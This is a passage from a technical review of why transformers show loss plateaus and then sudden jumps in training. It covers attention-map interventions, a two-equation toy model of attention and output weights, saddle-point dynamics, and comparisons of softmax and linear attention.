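The measure uses absolute values because linear attention can produce negative entries. It is 1 if all attention goes to the correct inputs, and under 0.1 if attention is spread evenly over every input the network can attend to.

During training it rose from near 0 to about 0.8, far more gradually than the accuracy. It rose noticeably between steps 50 and 150, while the loss was almost flat. Repetition and cosine similarity fell over the same steps.

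Computing the measure requires knowing the correct attention map in advance, which is a practical limit. A quantity that rises before the loss falls may still be a side effect of whatever ends the plateau, so Gopalani and Hu changed the attention map directly.

### Changing the map during training

In the first set of experiments, they multiplied the correct entries of the map by a constant $c$, for every output except the first, and continued training. A constant above 1 strengthens the head's existing correct attention, and a constant below 1 weakens it. In the second set, they froze some parts of a fully trained network and retrained the rest from random values.

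| Change | Plateau | Cosine similarity between positions |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Rises to about 0.95 |
| Correct entries × 10 from the start | Shorter | Peaks briefly at about 0.6 |
| Correct entries × 0.5 or × 0.2 | Longer | Stays high for longer |
| Final $W_Q$, $W_K$ and embeddings | None of any significance | Rises to about 0.45 |
| Final $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$, $W_O$ and embeddings | None of any significance | Rises to about 0.15 |
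| Final feed-forward network | Yes | Still collapses |
| Final embeddings and output layer | Yes | Still collapses |

(The embeddings are the vectors that stand for each token and position before the attention layer, and $W_O$ is the matrix that carries the head's result back into the network.)

Multiplying the correct entries by 10 also worked partway through the plateau. When Gopalani and Hu began at step 25, 50 or 75, the similarity dropped at once, and the network then repeated itself less and solved the task. Attention can clearly lengthen or shorten the plateau. But the multiplication both gives later layers a better mix of inputs and multiplies the gradient on the correct scores by the same constant, since $\partial L / \partial s_{ij}$ becomes $c\, b_{ij}$. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of better attention from the effect of a larger gradient for improving it.

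Freezing the final attention weights avoids this problem because the map no longer has to be learned. The rest of the network then learned the task quickly, so the feed-forward network can learn to add modulo 17 without much delay if it receives the right two numbers. This is the best evidence in the study that the map is the bottleneck. Freezing $W_V$ and $W_O$ as well sped up learning only slightly but reduced the collapse much further, so these matrices also contribute to the parallel vectors.

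The runs with a final feed-forward network are harder to interpret. Gopalani and Hu conclude that starting with this network already trained helps little compared with starting with the attention map. But the network was trained on the output of one particular attention layer, so a new, randomly initialized attention layer has to learn both where to attend and how to produce output in the form the frozen network was trained on. None of the runs fixed the whole path from the attended values to the answer, including $W_V$ and $W_O$, and left only $W_Q$ and $W_K$ to learn. Such a run would show whether learning where to attend is slow even when the rest of the path is already trained.

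An earlier experiment shows that the right attention does not help a network that has not learned to use it. In *Abrupt Learning in Transformers*, Gopalani, Lubana and Hu (2024) trained a four-layer transformer with softmax attention to fill in missing entries in 7 × 7 matrices, whose rows and columns were related closely enough for the network to infer those entries. The loss dropped suddenly at about step 15,000. Until then, the network copied the entries it could see and answered roughly 0 for the others. Its measured squared error was 0.224, close to the 2/9 (about 0.222) expected from always answering 0.

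Gopalani and colleagues then took the network from step 4,000 and, without training the network further, replaced its query, key and value matrices with those from the end of training. The error on the missing entries was 0.225, no better than before. The frozen-attention runs on the moving-window task succeeded because the other layers could adapt during training. In the matrix network, the final attention matrices may also have been incompatible with the embeddings, which were still those from step 4,000.

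### An independent test of the same intervention

Baherwani and colleagues tried a similar intervention on two other tasks. In the first, the network reads 16 random bits and outputs 16 more. Each output bit records whether the number of ones among three particular input bits is odd. A one-layer transformer's loss fell in sudden drops, each when the network learned the right three inputs for one more output. In the drop the paper highlights, two heads went from attending roughly uniformly to attending to the right inputs for that output.

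They then added a constant to the attention scores of the correct inputs before softmax, and the network learned the task smoothly and almost at once. The second task was to continue a grid in which each cell depends on three neighbouring cells in the previous row. With 512 cells in a row, a four-layer transformer made no progress in 10,000 steps. With the added constant, it learned immediately.

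These results extend the finding to other tasks and deeper networks, but they don't show which of the two accounts of the plateau is right. The transformers used softmax, and raising the scores of the right tokens also moves those scores out of the range where softmax passes little gradient, so Hoffmann and colleagues would predict the same improvement. Of the interventions described so far, only Gopalani and Hu's runs with linear attention rule out softmax as the cause.

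Baherwani and colleagues' comparison with MLP-Mixer is more informative. This architecture has no queries or keys and mixes positions through a single learned matrix that is the same for every input. It learned the bit task about ten times faster than the transformer, so the parities themselves don't explain the transformer's slowness. Producing a fixed map from queries and keys seems to be slow, at least here. On the grid task, MLP-Mixer did worse than the transformer, probably because it has to learn the same three-cell pattern separately for every position.

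In all of these tasks, the correct attention maps depend only on position. Baherwani and colleagues caution that maps that depend on content, such as those of induction heads, may behave differently.

### Other tasks and larger models

Gopalani and Hu repeated the basic experiment on six more tasks and recorded what the network could do during the plateau.

| Task | What the network must output | What it can do on the plateau |
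|---|---|---|
| Moving-window sum | Sums of neighbouring inputs | Copy the first input |
| Prefix sum | Running totals modulo 17 | Copy the first input |
| Permutation | The inputs in an order given in the sequence | Output the right numbers in the wrong order |
| Addition | The sum of two numbers of up to four digits | Give the leading digit, which is 0 or 1 |
| Histogram | How often each input occurs | Repeat one token |
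| Reversal | The inputs backwards | Very brief plateau |
| Copying | The inputs unchanged | Very brief plateau |

Counting constant repetition as a partial solution to the histogram task is generous. In the permutation task, the repetition had faded by step 100, before the partial solution appeared, so repetition and partial solutions don't always occur together. On the moving-window task, the plateau, repetition and collapse also appeared with two, four and six layers, with several heads, and with plain gradient steps instead of the Adam optimiser, though narrower networks took longer.

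They also looked for these symptoms in language models. They gave early checkpoints of four Pythia models, with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, 100 school science questions and had each model generate eight tokens per question. Before training, the average cosine similarity between the vectors for these tokens was between 0.4 and 0.65. Within a few training steps it rose above 0.9, and many answers consisted of one repeated token, such as a line break. In the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2, another openly released language model, the similarity was about 0.93 at step 150, the earliest available checkpoint, and fell to about 0.43 by step 600.

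Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, found a similar result with a different measure. They estimated how many independent directions a model's vectors span. In both model families, this number collapsed at the start of training, while the learning rate was still rising. Early checkpoints produced repetitive text mostly unrelated to the prompt.

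The collapse in large models is therefore well supported, but it provides little evidence about the role of attention. Neither group intervened on the attention maps of these early checkpoints. The models' overall loss was falling during this period, so there was no plateau to explain. Li and colleagues also reproduced a similar early phase in a small linear model without attention, which learned the frequent classes first. Patching later attention maps into earlier Pythia checkpoints provides stronger evidence that attention holds back particular skills in language models.

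### Why the map is slow to learn

Gopalani and Hu list as open questions why the network learns the attention map so slowly, how the speed relates to the difficulty of a task, and what causes the early collapse.

Copying, one of their own tasks, needs an attention map about as detailed as the one for the moving-window sum, with a different input for each output, yet its plateau is very short. This may be because a single correct entry in the map lowers the loss much more in copying. Attending to the right input reveals the whole answer and can lower the loss on that output by 2.77 nats. In the moving-window sum, attending to one of the two right inputs lowers the loss by at most 0.06 nats, and attending to both helps little until later layers can add them.

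In the formula for linear attention, this difference appears in $b_{ij}$, the one factor that remained without softmax. It depends on $W_V$, $W_O$ and everything after them. While those parts can't use an input, the score for that input gets little gradient, even if it is the right one to attend to. Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, proved a result in this direction for the simpler task of detecting whether a certain symbol occurs in a string. Taking one gradient step on attention and then training the output layer fails, but the network can learn the task if the output layer takes a step first.

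## The case that attention and output weights wait for each other

Han and Ghoshdastidar's proof suggests that a head cannot learn where to attend until the weights that follow can use its output. Those weights learn slowly while the head passes on mostly irrelevant tokens. In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) modeled this mutual dependence with two equations and used them to estimate how long the plateau lasts.

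### One relevant token among many

The input is a sequence of $T$ tokens, each a vector of $d$ random numbers with mean 0 and variance $1/d$. The right answer is

$$y^* = W^* x_T$$

where $x_T$ is the last token and $W^*$ is a fixed matrix. Only the last token matters. The network has to discover which position is relevant and also what to do with the token there, and the training signal contains nothing but the answer.

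The model is a stripped-down attention head:

$$y = W \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t x_t, \qquad \alpha = \text{softmax}(a)$$

The model learns one attention score $a_t$ per position directly, without queries or keys, so its attention is the same for every input. The matrix $W$ stands in for the value and output matrices and everything after them. All scores start at zero, so each token initially gets $1/T$ of the attention. $W$ also starts at zero. The loss is half the squared error and starts at 0.5.

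The irrelevant tokens are interchangeable, so their scores stay equal, and $W$ grows only in the direction of $W^*$. Two numbers therefore describe the whole network. One is the score advantage $\Delta a$, the relevant token's score minus that of any other token. The other is the output weight $w$, which measures how far $W$ has moved towards $W^*$ and has a target of $\sqrt d$. The relevant token's attention weight is

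$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1 + (T-1)\,e^{-\Delta a}}$$

### The two equations

Let $r = \sqrt d - \alpha w$ be the error that remains. In the limit of very small gradient steps, the two numbers change at these rates:

$$\dot w = \frac{1}{d}\left(\alpha r - \frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{T-1}\,w\right)$$

$$\dot{\Delta a} = \alpha(1-\alpha)\,\frac{w}{d}\left(r + \frac{1-\alpha}{T-1}\,w\right)$$

In the equation for $w$, $r$ is multiplied by $\alpha$ because only that share of the relevant token reaches $W$. The second term comes from the irrelevant tokens, which also pass through $W$ and add random error to the output. This error pushes $w$ down a little.

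In the equation for $\Delta a$, the factor $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ is the slope of softmax. The first term in the bracket is the gain from attending more to the relevant token, and the second is the gain from letting in less noise. Both terms are multiplied by $w$. While $w$ is zero, attention gets no gradient, because the output is zero wherever the head attends.

At the start, only $w$ changes, at a rate of $1/(T\sqrt d)$. With 512 tokens of 64 entries each, that is 1/4,096 per unit of time. Once $w$ has grown a little, the score advantage begins to rise. More attention on the relevant token makes $w$ grow faster, and a larger $w$ makes that attention grow faster. Because of this loop, the loss stays flat for a long time and then drops suddenly.

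Both of the possible causes discussed earlier appear in the second equation. At the start, the softmax slope is about $1/T$ and $w$ is zero. Removing softmax would remove only the first obstacle, which fits Gopalani and Hu's finding that a plateau remains under linear attention.

### How long the plateau lasts

Zucchet and colleagues estimated the wait by replacing the equations with linear approximations around the starting point. Writing $\lambda = 1/(T\sqrt d)$, these are

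$$\dot w = \lambda(1 + \Delta a), \qquad \dot{\Delta a} = \lambda w$$

Starting from zero, the solution is $w = \sinh(\lambda t)$ and $\Delta a = \cosh(\lambda t) - 1$, and the loss is approximately

$$L \approx \tfrac12\big(1 - \lambda \sinh(2\lambda t)\big)$$

The loss has fallen by a fraction $\varepsilon$ when $\lambda \sinh(2\lambda t) = \varepsilon$. Solving for $t$ gives the escape time:

$$T_\varepsilon = \frac{T\sqrt d}{2}\,\text{arcsinh}\big(\varepsilon T \sqrt d\big) \approx \frac{T\sqrt d}{2}\,\ln\big(\varepsilon T\sqrt d\big)$$

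The last step drops a factor of 2 from inside the logarithm, which lowers the results below by about 9%. For $T = 512$, $d = 64$ and an 80% fall in the loss, the escape time is $2{,}048 \times \ln 3{,}277$, or about 16,600 time units. With $T = 256$ instead, it is about 7,600. The simulations used a learning rate of 1, so one time unit is one gradient step.

The formula is a better guide to how the wait scales than to how long it is. The plateaus in the simulations closely followed

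$$1.51\; T^{0.99}\, d^{0.49}$$

which gives only about 5,600 for the longer sequence and 2,800 for the shorter one. The formula is three times too high because it uses the linear approximation far from the starting point. At 16,600 time units, the linear equations put $w$ near 29, although its target is 8.

The main thing they leave out is that softmax makes attention grow exponentially with the score advantage. A calculation that keeps the exponential comes much closer. While $\alpha$ is small it is roughly $e^{\Delta a}/T$, so without the noise terms the equations become $\dot w = \lambda e^{\Delta a}$ and $\dot{\Delta a} = \lambda w e^{\Delta a}$. Dividing one by the other gives $\Delta a = w^2/2$. The time needed to reach a given $w$ is then

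$$t = T\sqrt d \int_0^{w} e^{-u^2/2}\, du$$

This time is at most $\sqrt{\pi/2}\; T \sqrt d$, or about $1.25\, T\sqrt d$, so the jump must happen by then. This bound is about 5,100 time units for 512 tokens and 2,600 for 256. It contains no logarithm, which explains why the fitted exponents of $T$ and $d$ are so close to 1 and ½.

The same calculation shows how the loop develops for $T = 512$ and $d = 64$. The last column is the loss the network would have if its attention became perfect while $w$ stayed the same.

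| Time | Output weight $w$ (target 8) | Attention on the relevant token | Loss, as a share of the start | Loss with perfect attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2% | 100% | 100% |
| 3,500 | 1 | 0.3% | 99.9% | 77% |
| 4,900 | 2 | 1.4% | 99% | 56% |
| 5,100 | 3 | 15% | 89% | 39% |

After the jump, attention learns more slowly than the output weight. The output weight quickly adjusts to the best value for the current attention, and for a while it overshoots its target, which compensates for the still-incomplete attention. The softmax slope shrinks as $\alpha$ approaches 1, so the last improvements in attention take a long time.

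### Putting the right attention in early

The last column of the table may explain why two similar experiments had different results. Gopalani, Lubana and Hu transplanted the final attention matrices into their matrix-filling network at step 4,000, about a quarter of the way to the jump, and the error did not improve. Baherwani and colleagues intervened much closer to the jump. For each head in a Pythia model, they took the attention map from the first checkpoint that got a task right and inserted it into the previous checkpoint, usually 1,000 steps earlier. They kept the 16 heads whose maps most raised the probability of the right answer. Patching all 16 at once recovered most of the jump in probability. Patching fewer recovered less, and continuing a repeated string required both a previous-token head and a copying head.

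The later layers of the Pythia models could therefore already use information that their attention did not yet deliver. In the toy model, this is true at the end of a plateau but not early on, when $w$ is still too small for perfect attention to help much. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two experiments differ in much more than timing and Baherwani and colleagues picked the heads by their effect on the same examples.

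### Two kinds of repetition

Anything that strengthens one side of the loop early should shorten the plateau. In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, Lampinen, D'Angelo and colleagues tested two kinds of repetition in the data, which the paper's slides illustrate with the Harry Potter books. In-context repetition is Harry's name appearing several times within one chapter. Cross-sample repetition is his name appearing more often than Sirius Black's across the books.

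In in-context repetition, the relevant token appears $B$ times in the sequence, always at the same positions. At the start, the copies together receive $B/T$ of the attention instead of $1/T$, so both $w$ and the attention scores get larger gradients. $T/B$ therefore replaces $T$ in the escape time. With the same substitution, the fitted law matched the simulations almost perfectly, so two copies halve the plateau.

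For cross-sample repetition, the relevant token is one particular vector with probability $p$ and random otherwise. $W$ learns to handle this frequent vector early. That is enough to give attention a useful gradient, and because the relevant position is always the same, the improved attention helps with all the other vectors too. The length of the plateau is now proportional to

$$\frac{T\sqrt d}{\sqrt{p^2 d + (1-p)^2}}$$

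With $d = 64$ and $p = 0.2$, the denominator is about 1.8, so the plateau is a little over half as long. The simulations followed this expression with an exponent of 1.02. The plateau also became shorter when the researchers measured the loss on data without repetition.

With cross-sample repetition, the network leaves the plateau sooner, but even in the toy model it takes longer to reach a very low loss. The frequent vector takes up training examples that would otherwise train $W$ on the other vectors.

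### Transformers and the choice of optimiser

Because the toy model omits most of a transformer's components, Zucchet and colleagues also trained a two-layer, four-head transformer that was standard except that it had no normalisation layers. They made the task more realistic by placing the relevant token at a random position and marking it with an extra entry in its vector. The loss again stayed flat and then dropped sharply. Power laws still described the plateau, but with different exponents.

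| Setting | Exponent of $T$ | Exponent of $d$ |
|---|---|---|
| Toy model | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| Two layers, four heads, Adam | 0.80 | 1.29 |
| One layer, one head, plain gradient steps (SGD) | 1.07 | 1.44 |
| One layer, one head, Adam | 0.57 | 1.31 |
| Relevant token at a fixed position, Adam | 0.29 | 1.22 |

In-context repetition still had the same effect as shortening the sequence, since the exponents of $B$ and $T$ were equal in size and opposite in sign. Cross-sample repetition also shortened the plateau, but no power law fitted those results. The theory correctly predicts the direction of each effect but not the values of the exponents. It is furthest off for $d$, whose measured exponent is more than twice the predicted one.

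On the hardest versions of the task, Adam left the plateau almost a hundred times sooner than SGD, with the learning rate tuned by hand for each. Doubling the sequence length made the plateau about twice as long with SGD but only about 1.5 times as long with Adam. This makes sense if small gradients cause the plateau, because Adam, like AdamW, partly compensates for them. A forecast based on the equations for plain gradient steps will therefore be badly off for most real training runs.

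Sequence length affected the plateau less when the relevant token was always in the same position. Doubling the length then made the plateau about 20% longer, compared with about 50% when the network had to find the token by its mark. This supports Baherwani and colleagues' caution that attention based on content may behave differently from attention based on position.

The two groups' results on the number of heads conflict. Zucchet and colleagues found that more heads made the plateau slightly longer, although they did not retune the learning rate for each size. Baherwani and colleagues found that more heads made learning more efficient on their synthetic tasks, while larger heads stopped helping beyond a minimum size. The results may differ because the bit task needs a different attention pattern for every output, which makes extra heads useful, whereas Zucchet and colleagues' task needs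 only one pattern.

### Associative recall

The single-token task has its sparse attention pattern built in. Zucchet and colleagues also tested the idea on associative recall, which a transformer usually solves by forming an induction head. The input is a list of pairs followed by a query. In the sequence YI AX UR ZY CA Z, the query is Z and the answer is Y, because Y followed Z earlier. The pairs change from sequence to sequence, so the network can't memorise them.

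A four-layer transformer showed one sudden jump, even though the solution needs two attention patterns in different layers. Both patterns sharpened at the same time. The number of steps to reach 5% accuracy followed

$$0.55\; N_{\text{tokens}}^{0.79}\; N_{\text{pairs}}^{2.25}$$

where $N_{\text{tokens}}$ is the size of the vocabulary and $N_{\text{pairs}}$ the number of pairs in the sequence. Doubling the vocabulary makes the wait 1.7 times as long, and doubling the number of pairs makes it almost five times as long.

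Zucchet and colleagues suggest that the second exponent is so high because the two attention patterns depend on each other, as $w$ and attention do in the toy model, and each adds its own dependence on length. This fits a proof, cited in *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026), that an induction head in a simplified two-layer transformer with linear attention forms in two stages, one taking time proportional to the sequence length and the other to its square. But the exponent of 2.25 may also partly reflect the learning rate. Zucchet and colleagues tuned it for each setting because tasks with many pairs or a large vocabulary needed a smaller one, which by itself lengthens the wait.

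Repetition helped here too, even on test data without repetition. In-context repetition made the jump come up to four times sooner, and cross-sample repetition up to twice as soon. Too much repetition led to solutions that did not generalise. If the query appears several times in the list, for example, the network can answer with the most frequent value without looking up the match. Training accuracy still rises early, but accuracy on lists without repetition suffers. With heavy repetition, accuracy on those lists sometimes began to improve only late in training, much as in grokking, probably because the training data still contained a few lists without repeats. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* reports that the frequency and reliability of repeated word pairs strongly influence whether induction heads appear in language models at all.

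### From one near-stationary point to the next

A stationary point is a set of parameter values where the gradient of the loss is zero. It is a saddle point if the loss curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others. The toy model starts close to a saddle point. The gradient there is tiny, and the loss curves downwards if $w$ and $\Delta a$ increase together and upwards if one increases while the other decreases. Gradient descent moves away from a saddle point slowly at first, then faster and faster.

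Attention isn't necessary for this. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe the same feedback in a model that multiplies its input by two parameters, $a$ and $b$, whose product should equal a target $S$. The gradient of $a$ contains the factor $b$ and the other way round. If both start at the same small value and the input has variance 1, the exact solution is an S-shaped curve:

$$\frac{a(t)\,b(t)}{S} = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\dfrac{S}{a(0)\,b(0)} - 1\right)e^{-2St}}$$

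With a target of 1 and both parameters starting at 0.01, the product reaches half its target at time 4.6, and most of the rise happens between 3.5 and 5.7. A model with a single parameter starting at zero would reach half the target at time 0.7, with no plateau. A plateau can therefore arise wherever a network multiplies two sets of small weights. In Zucchet and colleagues' model, the wait also depends on the sequence length $T$, because the relevant token starts with only $1/T$ of the attention.

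A network with many such products can pass through several plateaus in a row. *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase* (Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues, 2023) proved this for a simplified transformer whose attention matrices have nonzero entries only on the diagonal, so each query entry multiplies one key entry and each value entry multiplies one output entry. If all of these entries start at a tiny size $s$, each pair grows exponentially at its own rate. The fastest pair reaches a noticeable size after a time proportional to $\ln(1/s)$, while the others are still negligible. The loss then drops within a comparatively short time, and the network settles near another saddle until the next pair has grown. The rank of the attention matrices, meaning the number of independent directions they use, rises by at most one in each stage.

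The proof assumes diagonal matrices, very small initial weights and gradient flow (gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps). Boix-Adserà and colleagues also trained vision transformers without these simplifications. The difference between the trained and initial weights again had low rank, and the rank grew gradually, more visibly on ImageNet than on a smaller image collection. These results support the claim that the weights grow step by step, but they don't show that saddles cause plateaus in ordinary training.

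Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, extended the account to several kinds of network. They proved that a stationary point of a network with few attention heads is also a stationary point of the same network with more heads, for instance if the extra heads have zero weights. The best solution with one head can therefore be a saddle for a network with two. Their analysis of the path between saddles covers two-layer networks that start with small weights. Plateaus arise in linear networks because the data make some directions grow faster than others, and in linear attention because random differences at the start let one head grow before the rest. The same network can learn smoothly from a different starting point.

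These saddles often correspond to partial solutions. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) shows that when transformers learn to predict a token from the $n-1$ tokens before it, solutions that use a shorter history are near-stationary points, which explains why training slows down near them.

### How several heads divide the work

In *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026) studied this staged learning with softmax attention and several heads. In their main task, the next token depends on the previous 12. The nearest four have the most influence, the next four less and the farthest four the least. A one-layer transformer with three heads could use one head for each group from the start, but the heads specialized in stages. At step 60, all three attended mostly to the nearest four tokens. By step 300,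 one head had moved to the second group, and by step 1,000 each head had its own group.

To see what the network could do at each stage, Yüksel and colleagues trained other transformers that had access to only the last 4, 8 or 12 tokens. The full network's predictions first came close to those of the 4-token network, then the 8-token network and finally the 12-token network. The full network therefore learned each attention pattern together with how to use the tokens that pattern selects, as the loop between attention and output weights would suggest.

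The heads must differ at the start to learn all the patterns. In a simplified version of the network, smaller initial attention weights made learning slower. With initial weights of exactly zero, the heads stayed identical and learned only the first pattern. When all three groups were equally important, the network learned one pattern first and then the other two together, so learning had one fewer stage.

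With smaller datasets, the network completed fewer stages and used only the most important positions. Lavie and colleagues found something similar in a theory of a single softmax head that has to copy the previous token. The head attends evenly to all tokens when the training set has fewer than about 300 sequences, and switches abruptly to the copying pattern above that size. They confirmed the transition in standard training with Adam.

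Yüksel and colleagues prove their results for a simplified regression task. Each group is a single position, the tokens are uncorrelated, and the matrices that determine their effects are orthogonal and differ in strength. Attention depends only on position, as in Zucchet and colleagues' model, the closest earlier case with one head. If the heads start nearly identical, they move together towards the strongest pattern for a limited time. For the next stage, the proof uses an approximation in which one head moves away while the others adjust quickly. It also requires that head to start with a slight lean towards the second pattern.

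Zucchet and colleagues' derivation assumes that attention starts exactly uniform, $W$ starts at zero, the columns of $W^*$ have length 1, and $T$ and $d$ are large. These conditions seem fairly harmless, since simulations with random initial weights, 256 tokens and noisy batches of 32 examples still followed the two equations closely. Gradient flow is a more serious assumption, and the results on stages also rely on it. Switching from SGD to Adam changed both the length of the plateau and its exponents. Even under gradient flow, according to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), nobody has yet proved that deeper networks in general move from saddle to saddle throughout training.

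## Whether softmax, the number of steps or the input length sets the wait

A plateau can occur without softmax, but softmax might make it longer, as it did on Gopalani and Hu's moving-window sum. On another simple task, however, models with softmax attention learned much faster than models with linear attention.

### A task on which softmax is faster

Sparse XOR is the smallest case of computing a parity from unknown inputs. The network reads $d$ numbers, each 1 or −1, and the answer is $-x_i x_j$ for two positions that stay the same throughout training. Neither number says anything about the answer without the other. In *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse XOR with Polylogarithmic Parameters*, Han and Ghoshdastidar used two attention heads, with attention weights $a_i$ and $a'_i$, and a fixed rule that multiplies their outputs:

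$$f(x) = -\Big(\sum_i a_i x_i\Big)\Big(\sum_i a'_i x_i\Big)$$

Each position has a random vector of $m$ entries, and its attention score is the dot product of that vector with the head's query vector. Training changes only the two query vectors. The position vectors, the attention values and the output rule stay frozen at suitable settings, so the query vectors can learn without later layers having to learn first.

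At the start, each head spreads its attention almost evenly. If it were exactly even, the gradient of the expected squared error would be

$$-\frac{2}{d^2}\Big(1 - \frac{2}{d}\Big) \ \text{ for a relevant position's score}, \qquad +\frac{4}{d^3} \ \text{ for any other}$$

With 30 positions, these are −0.0021 and +0.00015. One factor of $1/d$ comes from the slope of softmax. The other is the small share of attention that the second head gives to the partner position, so each head slows the other's learning. The gradient is tiny but points in the right direction, since a step raises the two relevant scores and slightly lowers all the others.

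A large step can make up for a tiny gradient that points in the right direction. Han and Ghoshdastidar's theorem uses a learning rate of at least $m^{3/2}d^2$, which is about 80,500 for 30 positions and 20-entry vectors. A single step of that size raises the relevant scores by roughly 170 and moves nearly all the attention to the two relevant positions. The heads start with opposite query vectors, so each slightly favours a different position, and the step amplifies that preference until each head attends to its own position. Saturation helps here because an attention weight cannot exceed 1, however far its score overshoots.

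In 50 runs at this learning rate, almost every softmax network converged within the first few epochs. With linear attention, the loss fluctuated around 0.5, and only about half of the runs converged, after much longer training. When each score was passed separately through an S-shaped function, the loss stayed near 0.9 in most runs. At a learning rate of 2, the softmax heads found the positions gradually, while both alternatives still failed in more than half of the runs. Han and Ghoshdastidar conclude that softmax is necessary for fast and reliable learning on this task. That seems too strong for a comparison at two learning rates, one of which they derived for softmax. Linear attention has no upper limit on its weights, so a learning rate of 80,500 may destabilize its training.

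These results are consistent with Hoffmann and colleagues' findings. At an ordinary learning rate, the small gradients do delay learning, and the number of training steps needed to raise a relevant score by a given amount grows with $d^2$. Han and Ghoshdastidar could make up for this because nothing else was training and the gradient favoured the right positions, but neither condition held in the image task.

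### When softmax acts like linear attention

In some settings, softmax attention behaves almost exactly like linear attention, so softmax can't explain much of the wait there. Boursier and Boyer (2026), in *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime*, studied long sequences of independent tokens from a normal distribution with mean 0 and covariance $\Gamma$. Softmax weights each token $x$ in proportion to $e^{a \cdot x}$, where $a$ depends on the query. Multiplying a normal density by $e^{a\cdot x}$ and rescaling it moves its centre to $\Gamma a$ and leaves its shape alone. With infinitely many tokens, the head's output for a query token $z$ is therefore

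$$W_V\,\Gamma\,W_K^\top W_Q\, z$$

(with each matrix acting on the vector to its right), which is linear in $z$. They also proved that the gradients converge to those of this limit. In their experiments, the parameters of a softmax model and a linear model stayed closer together during training when the sequences were longer.

Even in this limit, where softmax no longer has an effect, the output contains the product of $W_V$ and $W_K^\top W_Q$, so the mutual dependence that Zucchet and colleagues describe remains. But the result doesn't cover tasks with a single relevant token, because one token among infinitely many interchangeable ones has no influence on the output.

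Goel, Soltanolkotabi and Bartlett (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention*, used the same limit to design a faster training method. Their networks fit a fixed linear relation between tokens and responses. After a change of variables, the loss of a one-layer network is, up to a constant,

$$\tfrac12\,\|\tilde U \tilde V^\top - X\|^2$$

where $\tilde U$ and $\tilde V$ stand for the rescaled value and query-key matrices and $X$ is the target. This is the matrix version of the two-parameter product in the previous section. Gradient steps in the new variables amount to preconditioning, which means multiplying the gradient by suitable matrices before each step. A variant that also ties the two factors together provably reduces the excess loss exponentially with the number of steps, down to a floor that depends on the amount of data.

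The softmax stays in the network throughout, so it doesn't by itself prevent fast training. Better-scaled updates can be enough to speed up training, which fits the large advantage of Adam over plain gradient steps in Zucchet and colleagues' transformers. But this regression task has no hidden step and no particular token to find, and the proof requires a symmetric, positive definite target. It is unclear whether the method would shorten the plateau on a two-step task.

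Comparing waiting times also assumes that both kinds of attention can solve the task. *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention* (2025) describes a task, in which the answer depends on a single token, where linear attention fails. Softmax attention can predict perfectly at any sequence length, but the best error linear attention can reach approaches that of a trivial predictor as the sequence gets longer. A linear network trained on this task would appear to be stuck on a plateau, but more training couldn't help it.

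### Sharper transitions and another source of delay

Softmax can make a change more abrupt without making it later. Lavie and colleagues trained a softmax head and a linear head on training sets of different sizes. The softmax head switched abruptly to copying the previous token once the training set was large enough. As the training set grew, the linear head first learned to attend evenly to everything, then shifted gradually towards the previous token. For sequences of length $L$ and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the amount of data needed grows roughly as $L \ln^2 L$ with softmax and $L^{3/2}V^{1/2}$ without it. At length 25 with a vocabulary of five tokens, the thresholds were about the same, at roughly 300 and 320 sequences, so if softmax does reduce the data needed, the difference would appear only with longer sequences. These thresholds measure data, and the number of training steps may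 not follow the same pattern.

A softmax network can also get stuck for reasons other than saturation or untrained output weights. In *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) trained two heads to find the one token in ten that contained a signal. The signal had a constant part and a part whose sign flipped at random from one sequence to the next. The network averaged the two heads' outputs and had no value or output matrices to learn. Both heads picked up the constant part by about time 1, but they showed almost no alignment with the flipping part until about time 10, when they began to specialise.

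The heads start with nearly the same alignment to the flipping part, and they have to move apart to use it. With $D$ entries per token, each head's initial alignment with that part is about $1/\sqrt D$. If this alignment grows exponentially at a rate $r$, it becomes noticeable after a time of about $\ln(D)/(2r)$. Sagitova and colleagues proved that the wait grows with $\ln D$. They kept the sequence length constant, so their result doesn't show how longer inputs affect the wait.

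### Longer inputs and deeper rules

Baherwani and colleagues varied input length and task complexity separately. Their grid task is a cellular automaton, in which a lookup table gives each cell's colour from the three neighbouring cells in the previous row. In the main experiment, there were four colours and the network read 16 successive rows. They drew one of 256 tables for each sequence, so the network also had to work out from the earlier rows which table applied.

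They could also apply the table several times between one visible row and the next. At a depth of four, three rows stay hidden between each pair of visible rows. This adds hidden steps without making the input longer.

The plateau grew roughly in proportion to the number of cells in a row. Changing the number of tables, the depth or the number of colours didn't affect its length in most settings, except in runs that reached the 10,000-step limit. When the researchers biased attention towards the right cells, the plateau lasted about 100 steps at every row width. Adding rows first shortened the plateau and then lengthened it. With two rows of 64 cells, the network sees only 64 uses of a table that has 64 entries, which is usually too few to identify the table.

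This is good evidence that input length matters more than hidden steps for the first sign of progress, but weaker evidence about how long the task takes to learn. Baherwani and colleagues counted the plateau as over once the loss fell below 1.3 nats. Uniform guessing gives a loss of $\ln 4$, or 1.39 nats, and the lowest possible loss is near 0.09, so crossing this threshold takes less than a tenth of the possible improvement. A network might cross it by learning something much simpler than the rule. The researchers expect the number of tables and the depth to affect the total training time. With 64 tables, greater depth widened the advantage of networks with more layers, so the hidden steps mattered later on. They also kept the number of tokens per batch constant, so batches with wider rows had fewer sequences.

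The bit-task experiments varied how many input bits each output depends on. With 8 input bits, a one-layer transformer learned every version. With 16, learning was hardest when each output depended on about half of the bits. With 32, the model almost always failed to learn the task within 10,000 steps, unless each output depended on a single bit or on all of them.

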